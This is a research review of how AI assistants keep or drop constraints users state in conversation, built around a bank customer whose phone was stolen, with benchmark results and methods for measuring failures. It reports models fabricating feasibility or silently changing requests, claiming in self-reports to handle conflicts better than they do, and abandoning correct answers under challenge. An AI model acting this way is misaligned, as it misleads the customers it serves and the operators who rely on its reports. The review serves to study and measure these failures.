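Human helpers set a lower standard than one might expect. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) examines old chat logs in which people helped one another with Ubuntu, a free operating system. As in customer service, one person has a problem, the other proposes steps, and neither can see the other's screen. Annotators marked each point of "friction", where the conversation stalled because the two were assuming different things. In one case a helper suggested trying a command,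 and the other person typed the word "try" as part of it.

Friction occurred in 61% of the 200 conversations. It was nearly as common where the pair solved the problem (53%) as where they made no progress (64%), so a misunderstanding does not mean the conversation will fail. Sarkar and colleagues then looked more closely at 70 conversations to see how often one person asked the other for a repair and didn't get one.

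| Outcome | Conversations | Requests for repair | Left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some progress, or problem solved | 49 | 75 | 22.67% |
| No progress | 21 | 36 | 30.56% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but it rests on only 17 unanswered requests in the first group and 11 in the second. It would have disappeared if helpers had answered three more requests in the unsuccessful conversations, and chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The cause is also uncertain, since people may stop answering because they can see that a problem is beyond them. Still, people in this sample who were trying to help each other ignored about a quarter of the requests.

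Sarkar and colleagues also asked models to find the friction in all 200 transcripts. GPT-4o found 71% of the instances that the annotators had marked, but only 40% of the passages it picked out matched an instance they had marked. The annotators themselves often disagreed about where friction occurred. The models did better when somebody had openly asked for a repair. They missed an exchange in which a helper recommended a program called nmap and the other person, wanting to know how to use it, wrote, "how about nmap?" The helper took this as a suggestion and replied that nmap was what they had said.

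A customer who says "I just told you my phone was stolen" openly signals a misunderstanding. "How would I read it?" is more like the question about nmap, because its meaning depends on noticing that the assistant has just offered to send a text message. If the pattern seen when assistants read transcripts also holds when they take part in conversations, they are more likely to miss the problem when a customer politely asks how they would read the message.

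### When the user supplies a correction

When a user objects, the assistant has to use the objection. *No that's not what I meant* (Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues, 2023) presents the first large collection of third-position repairs for question answering, which are corrections users make when an answer shows that the system misunderstood them. For example, a user asks for the name of the princess in *Frozen*, the system answers "Elsa", and the user says, "no I mean the name of the younger sister". Crowd workers wrote two such corrections for each of 3,305 ambiguous questions.

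The researchers gave some of these exchanges to GPT-3 Davinci, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time. They compared its reply after the correction with its reply to a version of the question that was clear from the start, excluding questions it couldn't answer even when they were clear. The two replies matched in 11.7% of cases, and in 31.9% when the prompt included ten worked examples of repair. Exact matching is strict, and it counted "Ministry of Information" as different from "British Ministry of Information", but many of the mismatches were real, such as naming the wrong actor.

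A second experiment suggests that Davinci usually understood the user's correction, even though it often failed to answer accordingly. When Balaraman and colleagues asked it to rewrite the original question to include the correction, again with ten examples, two of the researchers rated its rewrites 4.56 out of 5 for avoiding the misunderstanding.

Later models are much better at the simple case. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and six small open models on short written conversations modelled on patterns from conversation analysis. In one pattern, a user corrected an earlier question with words like "No, I meant…". Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a suitable kind of reply in 95% of cases in everyday conversation, but in only 70% of business requests, where the assistant had to collect several details before it could help. The open models ranged from 35%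 to 95% on the business requests. Models tended to keep asking for details they already had instead of fulfilling the corrected request.

The two percentages for Claude Haiku 4.5 are rough because each is based on 20 examples, so 95% is 19 examples and 70% is 14. *NC-Bench* also scores the type of reply and not whether its content is right, so a confident answer that offered to text a code to the stolen phone could pass.

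In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected 1,000 cases from real chats in which a user had complained about or corrected a reply, and had models revise the reply with and without seeing the user's feedback. Google's Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's issue in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 53% with it and 26% without. These rates are approximate, because another model judged whether each issue was resolved, and its verdicts on the real chats agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. The revising model also had an easier task than a live assistant, because the researchers had told it to improve the reply, so it didn't have to realise that anything was wrong.

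A bigger limitation for stated constraints is that Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, so they filtered out roughly half of what they had. Their example of feedback to exclude is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A locked-out customer's "My phone was stolen" would be excluded for the same reason. The results are encouraging about corrections in general, but they don't cover this kind.

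Even a model that accepts a correction may fail to identify which of its earlier assumptions to drop. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) treats finding the misread constraint as a separate task, to be done before the assistant continues.

### When the user only asks "Are you sure?"

Many users express doubt without explaining what is wrong. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested how five models react to such doubt, using 2,511 solvable maths problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones. In one unsolvable problem, someone arranges crayons in 16 rows of "-6 crayons", and the model has to work out how many crayons there are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 multiplied the numbers and answered −96.

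After each answer, the researchers asked the model one of three questions. "Are you sure?" does not indicate where the problem is, "Are you sure that −96 is correct?" points to the answer, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" proposes a replacement. The researchers chose 36 because it was not the answer to any of the solvable problems. The models' behaviour on the solvable problems varied greatly. The table gives ranges across the three questions.

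| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | at most 62.1% |

GPT-4o repeated its wrong answer 72–73% of the time on solvable problems and 73–77% on unsolvable ones. The distilled DeepSeek model corrected most of its mistakes but also abandoned 31–43% of its right answers. Models that were good at maths got few solvable problems wrong, so their figures for those wrong answers rest on few cases. Claude got only about 2% of the solvable problems wrong, or around 50.

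On the unsolvable problems, the models recognised at the first attempt that there was no answer in only 18% to 45% of cases. According to a fairly crude classifier, between 42% (Phi-4) and 70% (Claude) of the wrong replies mentioned the difficulty before giving a number. When the user asked whether it was sure, Claude corrected between 34% and 46% of its wrong answers. When the user suggested 36, it corrected 13%, and across the unsolvable problems it gave 36 as its answer 1,127 times. GPT-4o showed no tendency to adopt the suggestion.

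Smaller models can be even worse. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested one Qwen and one Llama model by challenging their answers. The models changed about 42% of their correct answers to wrong ones, and about 13% of their wrong answers to correct ones. Qwen gave in more often to a plain "Are you sure?" than to an emotional appeal, and Llama did the reverse. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports a similar imbalance when the disagreement comes from other models instead of a user.

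Both faults would hurt the bank customer. A stubborn assistant would offer to text a code again even after the customer corrected it. An assistant that gives way too easily may start with the right advice, to bring a passport to a branch, but drop that advice when the customer asks, "Are you sure? Can't I just use the app?" It would then suggest the app, which is on the stolen phone, and the customer would seem to have asked for this when they were only hoping for something quicker. Customers can't easily adapt to either fault because they usually don't know which model they are talking to or how it behaves when questioned.

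### How far maths problems resemble a customer's circumstances

Lachenmaier and colleagues chose maths because its answers are clearly right or wrong, and they expect the same patterns elsewhere. Those patterns may not hold in customer service. A maths problem contains everything needed to solve it, so "Are you sure?" gives a model no reason to abandon a correct answer. But a customer knows whether their phone was stolen, and the assistant doesn't. An assistant should normally let the customer's account settle which steps are practical, while holding firm about how the bank confirms identity. A single measure of how readily a model changes its answer can't distinguish these two situations. GPT-4o's firmness would be useful when a fraudster presses it to skip a check, but unhelpful when an honest customer says that the texts aren't arriving.

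The unsolvable maths problems are more like the case of a bank customer who has no options left, where the assistant should say so. Models that give a number for "-6 crayons" might well give this customer a login procedure. This is a guess, because it extends a result from maths to banking. A bank can also tell its assistant what to do when nothing works, and the maths prompts included no such instructions.

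The customer also offers a fact, which the three questions did not. *Not One Belief* (2026) suggests that the content of a challenge can matter a great deal. It tested four models on trivia questions they had answered wrongly, showing each model one sentence from a relevant document. The models corrected their answers in 90 of 111 cases when the sentence contained the answer, but in only 20 of 330 when it didn't. On questions the models had answered correctly, sentences without the answer cut their accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

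"I just told you my phone was stolen" falls between those two kinds of sentence. Unlike "Are you sure?", it contains the fact that rules out the texted code. But the customer doesn't know which other ways of proving identity the bank accepts, so the assistant still has to work out the answer.

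## How well do current models hold on to a constraint, and why do they lose it?

Models usually respect a constraint soon after a user states it, but less reliably as the conversation goes on. In long test conversations from mid-2026, even the best model missed many facts that users had mentioned early. The tests help identify the mistakes models make, several of which could lead an assistant to text a code to a stolen phone. Because the tests are deliberately hard, their scores don't show how often a bank's assistant fails.

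### Rules about form over 50 messages

*SEQUOR* tests whether models follow instructions about form in conversations of 50 user messages each. Its rules come from a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. The researchers removed rules that suited only certain tasks, that models tend to follow without being told, or that judges interpreted differently, which left 1,446, such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "Write 2 paragraphs".

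The test has 200 imaginary users, each with 50 questions that might come up during a day. Every user goes through seven versions of the test, for a total of 1,400 conversations. The questions stay the same and only the rules differ. In some versions, the user gives one rule or three at the start. In others, the user replaces the rule or adds another every five or ten messages, up to three rules at once. The last version mixes all of these at random. A reply passes only if it obeys every rule in force. Another model marks the replies, and it marked about 94% correctly in a check on answers written to obey or break a rule.

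The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the models lost between the first message and the fiftieth.

| Model | One fixed rule | Three fixed rules | Rule replaced every 10 messages | Rule added every 10 messages | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 40.0 | 9.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4.5 | 16.5 | 9.3 | 40.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 13.0 |
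| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 44.5 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 22.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 59.5 | 41.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 93.5 | 48.0 |
| Average of all 11 models | 26.1 | 37.5 | 22.7 | 65.4 | 27.2 |

GLM-4.7-Flash's score fell the least with one fixed rule, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored highest overall. In the mixed version, only Gemini and Qwen3-235B stayed above 70% throughout, and most of the others had fallen below 60% by the last message. Even Gemini ended below 60% when it had three rules to follow, whether they came together or one at a time.

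The large losses from adding rules are partly due to the number of rules, which rises from one to three during those conversations. But once models had all three rules, they did worse than in conversations that had three from the start. Constraints therefore seem harder to keep when users give them one at a time than when they give them together. Customers often reveal their circumstances one at a time. The locked-out customer mentions the theft first, and may have no reason to mention being abroad until the assistant suggests going to a branch.

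When the user replaced a rule, accuracy returned to about its original level, even at the 41st message. Models can evidently follow a new rule late in a long conversation, so length alone doesn't explain the losses. Length does seem to contribute, because accuracy fell faster after the replacement than it had at the beginning. The models could also still read the rules, since every rule in force in the mixed version had appeared within the previous 15 messages.

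Ten of the 11 models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), and the other is a lighter version of Google's Gemini. More expensive models might do better, but some operators will choose models like these to save money.

### Facts that users mention about themselves

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) includes cases closer to the stolen phone. In one conversation, a user choosing a restaurant mentions that their girlfriend has nut allergies, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home. The model has to leave out nuts without a reminder. Of the 273 conversations, 113 test whether a model uses an earlier detail in this way. The conversations are short, with at most ten turns.

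The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 41.4% of the whole test, which also covers standing instructions, edits to documents and consistency with earlier replies. The score is low partly because the researchers kept only conversations that at least three of six models had failed, then scored the same six models on them. This made an average above 50% unlikely. All six models date from 2024.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer conversations in Chinese between May and July 2026. Each of its 209 conversations has between 12 and 76 turns and ends with a request that the model can answer correctly only by using what came before. In 34 of them, the user mentions the crucial fact in passing. One user complains in the second message about cat hair on the couch, chats for some 40 messages about skincare, television and yoga, and then asks for ten pretty flowers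 for the home, naming lilies and roses. Lilies can kill cats, so a reply that lists any flower toxic to cats scores zero. A reply that avoids them earns further credit for pointing out the danger and suggesting safe substitutes.

The table gives scores out of 100 for seven of the 22 set-ups tested. Besides facts mentioned in passing, the tasks cover working out what "it" refers to and holding back an action when its conditions are not met.

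| Model | Fact mentioned in passing | Working out what "it" means | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 76.6 | 59.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1 | 49.9 | 64.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 59.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.2 | 67.9 | 62.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 48.9 | 78.0 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19.2 | 27.2 | 53.2 |

These scores include partial credit, and complete success was much rarer. GPT-5.5 did best, meeting every requirement in 41.1% of its replies across all six kinds of task in the test. Ye and colleagues picked the 209 conversations from 1,340 candidates, favouring hard ones that separated strong models from weak ones, so a customer who mentions a theft in an ordinary chat would probably fare better than the table suggests.

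### Three common errors

According to Ye and colleagues, three errors dominated the failures, and each could affect a locked-out customer.

Assistants tend to lose track of facts that users mention in passing. Suppose a customer asks about a card payment and adds, "Sorry for the typos, I'm on my sister's laptop because my phone was stolen." Twenty messages later, they ask to reset their password. By then the theft is a detail in an old message about something else, and the assistant may offer to text a code to the stolen phone. The assistant is less likely to make this mistake if the customer opens with "I can't log in, my phone was stolen," because the theft is then the reason for the conversation.

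Recalling the fact is not always enough. Grok 4.5 recognised that the user had a cat and that lilies are toxic, yet it recommended other flowers that poison cats. A model makes the same kind of mistake when it suggests using the authenticator app on a stolen phone.

Giving models more time to reason helps them use facts mentioned in passing. Ye and colleagues ran five models with and without an extended reasoning mode, and scores on these facts were 13 to 21 points higher with it. The facts were in the conversation either way, so the models without extended reasoning had failed to use information they already had.

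Models lose track of the item a user means when a more recent one also seems plausible. In one of the test conversations, the user sets a strict procedure for refund tickets, then spends a dozen turns on other kinds of ticket, the last of which needs no special handling. When the user then asks whether "it" still goes that way, meaning the refund tickets, models tend to answer about the last ticket discussed. Similarly, the locked-out customer might ask the bank to block the stolen phone's access to the app, discuss a replacement debit card, and then ask, "Have you blocked it yet?" An assistant that takes "it" to mean the card may answer no and block the card, so the thief still has access to the app and the customer has no way to pay.

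Some models act before the conditions for acting are met. In one example, a user lists the formal events that would justify quarantining a batch of medicine, such as a signed order. None of them has happened, but a manager wants a table of quarantine actions. The model should record what is known and what is still pending, and leave out the table. Some models wrote that there was no quarantine for now but still filled in the actions under "notes". In the bank's case, the customer might say that a replacement SIM card should arrive on Friday. If the assistant texts a code on Wednesday, it has treated the constraint as lifted before the customer has the number back.

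The best model scored only 64.8 for holding back, and extended reasoning raised or lowered the five models' scores by no more than three points. Ye and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning won't fix this problem and that models need training on examples where waiting is the right answer.

All of these conversations are artificial, but the types of error come from real complaints. Ye and colleagues first studied failed conversations with a large Chinese chatbot, then checked 1,875 others that a filter had flagged as likely to contain problems. Of these, 1,354 contained a serious problem. In 643 of those, slightly less than half, the chatbot lost track of the conversation in one of the six ways covered by the test. Most of the rest involved problems such as invented facts and broken tools.

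### Answers that come too early

An assistant can start to go wrong before the customer has mentioned the theft. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. One instruction was a maths problem about Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight. In the split version, the user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready, then says in later messages how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he wants, and how many melt.

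The 15 models tested averaged about 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. The six kinds of task included writing code and database queries. Scores fell even in conversations with only two turns.

Laban and colleagues separated this loss into two parts. Aptitude is how well a model does in its best attempts at a task, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst attempts. Aptitude fell only slightly, while unreliability rose a great deal. An assistant may therefore handle a report of a stolen phone perfectly in a demonstration and then fail with the next customer who says the same thing.

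The models wrote long replies, offered full solutions before they had the information they needed, filled the gaps with wrong assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those early attempts. A customer who writes only "I can't log in" may get a complete login procedure that starts with a texted code. This isn't an infeasible proposal yet, because the customer hasn't said that their phone was stolen. Once they do, the assistant should drop the procedure, but it may just adjust a step, for example by offering to call the same number instead of texting it.

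The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones show signs of the same problem. In a test by Ye and colleagues, a user kept revising a set of prices. Gemini 3.1 Pro's earlier replies still contained the old figures, and its final answer used one that the user had replaced.

### When the requirements conflict

Sometimes a user's requirements conflict, and no option meets them all. The locked-out customer may need to get into the account today without a phone, when the bank's only route that doesn't use a phone takes a week. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observed how 18 models carried out 86 everyday tasks for a simulated user, three times each. Another model sorted each response to a conflict into one of four categories.

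| Category | What the model does | What the bank customer might read |
|---|---|---|
| States infeasibility only | Explains that the request is impossible and offers nothing else | "You can't log in today without your phone." |
| States and offers alternative | Explains the conflict and suggests something feasible | "You can't log in today without your phone, but we can post you a new access code." |
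| Silently changes the request | Suggests something feasible without saying that the original request is impossible | "We'll post you a new access code." |
| Fabricates feasibility | Appears to meet the request by breaking or changing a requirement without saying so | "You can log in today. Just enter the code we text you." |

The fabricated answer contains an infeasible proposal and the silent change does not, but the silent change can still hurt a customer who waits at home for a letter without realising they need to borrow money in the meantime.

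Averaged over 14 of the models, the response explained the conflict and offered an alternative in 42.8% of cases. The other three categories made up the remaining 57.2%. Asked how they usually handle a conflict, however, all 14 models chose "explains the incompatibility and offers alternatives" every time. Because their answers never varied, the published measure of how closely each model's self-report matched its behaviour also gives the share of conflicts in which it really did this:

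| Model | Explained the conflict and offered an alternative |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 29% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% |

Song and colleagues report that Qwen's and especially Google's models more often broke or changed requirements without making this clear. Gemma 4 31B's rarest response was to say that the task was infeasible and stop there, at 1.0% of all judgements, including those on tasks without a conflict. This implies that the model silently changed requirements or fabricated something in at least 47% of its responses to conflicts. For the smaller Gemma 4 12B, the corresponding figures are 1.3% and at least 48%.

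The sorting is somewhat subjective. Across the 23 kinds of behaviour in the study, pairs of human annotators agreed on 63% of labels. Where a majority of annotators agreed on a label, the judging model matched it 84% of the time. Such disagreements could easily explain the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they are less likely to explain the larger gap between Opus 5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

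The study also checked whether models kept each requirement as they revised an answer. On average, in 27.4% of the relevant cases, models kept a requirement in some versions but lost or changed it in others, even though the simulated user could ask for at most two revisions. Models can therefore lose constraints in short conversations too.

### Causes outside the model

Ye and colleagues give each model the complete conversation. A deployed assistant often gives its model only part of the conversation, or less freedom to choose a reply. The assistant can then propose something the user cannot do, even though the same model would have avoided that proposal in a test.

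One cause is that the system retrieves a help article without accounting for the constraint. For example, a bank customer may say they have no phone, and the system may still retrieve the standard login article, which begins with a texted code. The operator may have told the model to answer only from the company's articles, to stop it inventing procedures. The model could say that this step won't work, but it can't describe the bank's other procedure if the article doesn't mention one. A weaker model may just summarise the article, which is the most recent and most relevant-looking text it has.

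A script that allows only one next step causes a different failure. Suppose the identity check waits for a six-digit code and treats any other message as a failed attempt. The customer writes "my phone was stolen", and the script finds no code and asks again. A better language model would not help, because the script decides what happens next. Customers may see the same sentence repeated word for word, whereas a language model tends to vary its phrasing.

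The bank may also have no remaining options to offer, in which case anything the assistant proposes from the bank's list is infeasible. Most tests leave this situation out. *SEQUOR* discarded sets of rules that no single reply could satisfy, and Laban and colleagues made sure that every conversation ended with enough information to solve the task. The cat owner can have roses, and many desserts contain no nuts, so both of those cases have a feasible answer.

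The nearest evidence is that models scored poorly at holding back, and the two Gemma models hardly ever told a user that something was impossible and stopped there. When Song and colleagues instructed them to do so, the share rose only to 7.8% and 9.7% of all judgements, which again include tasks without a conflict. When no feasible option exists, a model that has to propose something will propose something infeasible.

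### How errors compound

Suppose a customer is abroad, their phone was stolen, and their passport was in the same bag. If the assistant respects each of these three constraints 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it respects all three about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). More than a quarter of such customers would receive a proposal they can't use. With five constraints, the assistant would respect all of them 59% of the time.

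The same multiplication applies to the parts of a system. If the software includes the theft in the model's input 90% of the time, and the model accounts for it in 90% of those cases, the assistant gets it right 81% of the time, while an operator that tested only the model would expect 90%.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. The assistant would respect all three constraints 90% of the time if it always failed on them together, and 70% of the time if it never failed on two at once. The true figure must lie in between, and real errors do seem to cluster. The tasks in Ye and colleagues' test have about 30 requirements each on average, and GPT-5.5 earned 77% of the available credit. If it had met each requirement independently 77% of the time, it would have met all 30 less than once in a thousand replies. It met every requirement in 41% of its replies, so it must have done badly on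 some of the others.

Clustering also changes how errors affect customers. Suppose 5% of an assistant's proposals are infeasible. If the errors are independent, about 23% of customers who receive five proposals will get at least one they can't use. If the errors cluster, fewer customers are affected, but those customers get one unusable proposal after another. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to build on their own earlier mistakes, which suggests that errors cluster, and the affected customers may well be stuck in a loop.

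### Do tests of form predict behaviour towards facts?

Tests of form predict fairly well which models will be better at handling facts about a user's life, but not how often those models will fail. The 22 set-ups that Ye and colleagues tested on facts mentioned in passing were also tested on tasks made up largely of rules about form. In one of these tasks, a food blogger builds up dozens of requirements for a recipe, including banned characters, steps numbered in reverse and a word limit. The published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.90 between the two tests, where 1 would mean that both put the set-ups in the same order.

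That correlation covers models from the strongest to quite weak ones, but it is less helpful for choosing between good models. For example, Grok 4.5 scored nearly nine points higher than Kimi K2.6 on form but seven points lower on facts.

The scores are also far apart, averaging 73 on form and 45 on facts. Some of the gap comes from the marking, since a reply lost all its points for one toxic flower but only a share of them for one broken rule. Facts are probably also harder for models to handle. An instruction about form describes what the reply should look like, and the users in *SEQUOR* say that their rules apply to every reply. A customer who mentions a theft gives no such instruction, so the model has to infer what the theft rules out.

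In other ways, the customer's stolen phone is easier to keep track of. A ban on pronouns affects every sentence a model writes, whereas the theft matters only when a proposal depends on the phone. The theft is also the reason the customer got in touch, so it is harder to overlook than cat hair on a couch. A bank could reasonably use a test of constraints on form to decide which models to try, but the result won't show how often any of them will offer a texted code to someone whose phone was stolen.

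## How can the failure be measured in a live service?

An operator can measure the failure by taking a random sample of its conversations, marking what each customer said they could not do, and checking whether any of the assistant's later proposals require it. People can do this for a few hundred conversations. For the thousands that a large bank handles every day, software has to do most of the marking, and the operator must also estimate how often the software is wrong.

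### Marking constraints and proposals

Coders (people who label transcripts) have already searched a banking chatbot's logs for conversations that made no progress. Coding for infeasible proposals takes four steps.

1. Mark each stated constraint and the message in which it appears. "My phone was stolen" counts, and "I'd rather not go to a branch" does not. "I can't really get to a branch" goes into a separate category for unclear cases. If the customer later says the constraint no longer holds, mark that too.
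2. Mark each later proposal. A reply that lists six ways to log in contains six proposals. "Do you have the app on another device?" contains none.
3. Judge whether a constraint rules out the proposal, using only what the customer has said so far. An offer of a texted code made before the customer mentions the theft doesn't count. Coders also need a list of what each of the bank's remedies requires, or they will miss the ones that secretly depend on a phone.
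4. Mark what the customer did next, and then what the assistant did. The customer may object, ask a question, go along with the proposal or write nothing more. The assistant may offer something workable, offer something else that is infeasible, hand over to a person or just apologise.

A coder might fill in this sheet for the locked-out customer, who mentions the theft at the start:

| Proposal | Ruled out by | Customer's response |
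|---|---|---|
| Text a code | Stolen phone | Objects |
| Open the authenticator app | Stolen phone | Objects |
| Bring a passport to a branch | Nothing stated yet | Says they are abroad until the 30th |
| Post an access code to their home | Being abroad | Writes nothing more |

The assistant made four proposals after the customer stated a constraint, and three were infeasible. The other, a branch visit, counts as feasible because the customer hadn't yet said they were abroad.

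Three rates summarise a whole sample of such sheets:

| Rate | What to count | What to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Per proposal | Infeasible proposals | All proposals made after a stated constraint |
| Per conversation | Conversations with at least one infeasible proposal | Conversations in which a proposal followed a stated constraint |
| Repeats | Corrections after which the assistant again proposed something the same constraint rules out | All the customers' corrections of infeasible proposals |

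For the customer above, the first rate is three in four. The third is one in two, because the assistant suggested the stolen phone's app after the first objection but stopped suggesting the phone after the second. An operator needs all three rates. An assistant can improve the first by adding extra suggestions that work, but this doesn't help a customer who tries the wrong one first. The second rate tends to rise with conversation length, and the third comes closest to measuring doom loops.

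All three leave out conversations in which nobody stated a constraint, because an assistant can't make an infeasible proposal in those. Suppose a bank has 40,000 conversations in a month, 2,400 of them contain a constraint followed by a proposal, and the assistant makes an infeasible proposal in 256 of these. The failure rate is 10.7%. Dividing by all 40,000 gives 0.64%, which sounds negligible but mostly reflects how few customers stated a constraint. If a wave of phone thefts doubled the number of customers with a constraint, that figure would roughly double even though the assistant was no worse.

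Finding the 2,400 is also a detection problem, because software that searches for the word "stolen" will miss "some guy on a bike grabbed my mobile". The assistant may well have missed the same message, so leaving it out probably makes the measured failure rate lower than the true rate.

### What customers' complaints reveal

Some customers point out the failure, so an operator can search its transcripts for phrases like "I already said". *TRACE* (2026) describes a more elaborate method, in which a model looks for several signs of dissatisfaction and the software weights the model's confidence in each. Corrections get a weight of 1.0, repairs of a misunderstanding and repeated requests get 0.8, and giving up early gets 0.5.

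Searching for keywords alone can fail almost completely. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) studied a deployed system that books appointments and directs people to the right department. Its operator was already trying to spot frustrated users with a list of keywords, mainly profanity, insults and words for negative emotions. Three in-house experts marked whether the user was frustrated in each of 555 conversations from one week, 270 about bookings and 285 with the automated receptionist. The table compares the keyword list with the main alternatives the researchers tested. The last column combines both kinds of error for frustrated and calm users, and a perfect score is 1.

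| Method | Frustrated users found | Flags that were correct | Overall score (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 1% | 100% | 0.41 |
| Sentiment model, whole conversation | 92% | 34% | 0.34 |
| Sentiment model, last message only | 58% | 51% | 0.65 |
| Emotion model, last message only | 52% | 45% | 0.60 |
| Classifier using repetition, length and similar features | 46% | 78% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 96% | 74% | 0.86 |
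| GPT-4o, two examples | 66% | 92% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, two examples | 96% | 75% | 0.87 |

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues describe a conversation, reworded to protect the user, in which the user says they can come only after 6 pm because of work and the system suggests the next free slot anyway. The user shows no open anger, so searching for words from a list of insults finds nothing. GPT-4o also needed the context, scoring only 0.67 when given only the user's last message.

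These are 2024 models, and current ones may do better. A bigger problem is that frustration doesn't reliably show that the assistant proposed something infeasible. A user may be frustrated because every evening slot is taken, even if the assistant understood the request, while a patient user who is unavailable during working hours may politely turn down three slots in those hours. All the methods also raised false alarms in long negotiations, where people say "no" repeatedly without being upset. Complaints are therefore useful for choosing which transcripts to read first, but they are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate.

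Definitions matter even more when a model screens for any kind of problem. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a screen for any friction, difficulty or misalignment flagged 49.7% of 250,000 conversations. That category includes vague requests and wrong facts as well as proposals a user can't carry out.

Customers say less on the phone. *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (2017), an early attempt to find very bad chatbot conversations, assumed that one-word replies such as "no" or "okay" mostly do no harm. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It studied follow-up calls that an automated voice agent makes to eye patients, and found that about 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long. Human listeners had marked 39 one-word turns as frustrated, but each of five models caught only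 three or four of them from the transcript. In two calls, patients gave the same answer, "Some of the time", and listeners heard frustration in only one.

Sound helped only some of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 from the audio when the prompt told it to attend to how the patient spoke, but only 4 with the general prompt used for the transcripts. The human listeners had an advantage because they could play the surrounding turns, while the models heard each turn alone. Someone calling a bank who answers "fine" to an offer of a texted code may likewise be giving up, but coders can compare the offer with the theft without knowing how "fine" sounded.

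### Splitting one judgment into simple questions

A model asked to read a transcript and decide whether the assistant respected every constraint has to combine several judgments in one answer. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) shows how to separate them. It turns a written policy into narrow questions with fixed answers and ordinary code that combines the answers into a verdict. Small, cheap models can answer the questions.

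One of their four tasks is close to the repeat rate. The policy says that an assistant should hand a customer to a person once the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, in any wording. A message that adds a new constraint, a new question or important new information doesn't count. The task is to decide whether the assistant's last reply handed over exactly when it should have. One version of the program asks two yes-or-no questions:

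- Given the whole conversation, did the user raise the same unresolved request at least three times?
- Given only the assistant's last reply, does it connect the user with a human?

The code marks the assistant as right if both answers are yes or both are no. The second question is easier for a small model because it involves only one message and no counting.

OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano was right on 56% of 286 test conversations when it received the whole policy at once. Nearly half the correct answers were "False", so this was little better than guessing. Splitting up the policy raised that to 82%, and raised Gemini 3.5 Flash from 69% to 95%. Another method, which searches for a sequence of model calls, did slightly better than *SCOPE* with two of the three models tested, so splitting the task matters more than how *SCOPE* splits it.

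DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, answering questions written for GPT-5.4 nano, reached 91%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning about the whole policy, reached 78% and cost 46 times as much. Narrow questions can also give more consistent answers. On another task, two models answering narrow questions changed their verdict on 5% to 7% of examples over five runs, compared with 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 37% for GPT-5.5 on the whole task. An operator needs that consistency to tell whether its assistant improved between March and April.

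A badly worded question can still produce wrong verdicts very consistently. In one of Mazza and Levi's examples, a customer asks for a refund for a blender that never arrived, reports that the tracking page shows someone signed for it, and then asks again. The second message turns a lost parcel into a disputed delivery, so the policy doesn't count it as a repetition. But the draft question excluded only information that changed what the customer "fundamentally needs", so the program counted three requests instead of two. The draft also told the model to count any message reporting that a suggested solution doesn't apply. A customer who first mentions the theft when offered a texted code would be counted as repeating themselves, even though they were stating a new constraint.

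An operator could split the judgment about infeasible proposals into the same steps as the coding. The operator can use a model to check whether each customer message reports something about the customer's situation that rules out an action, and whether each assistant message suggests or requests a step. For each pair of such messages, the operator can then use the model to check whether a person in that situation could take that step. Code can track the order of the messages and do the counting.

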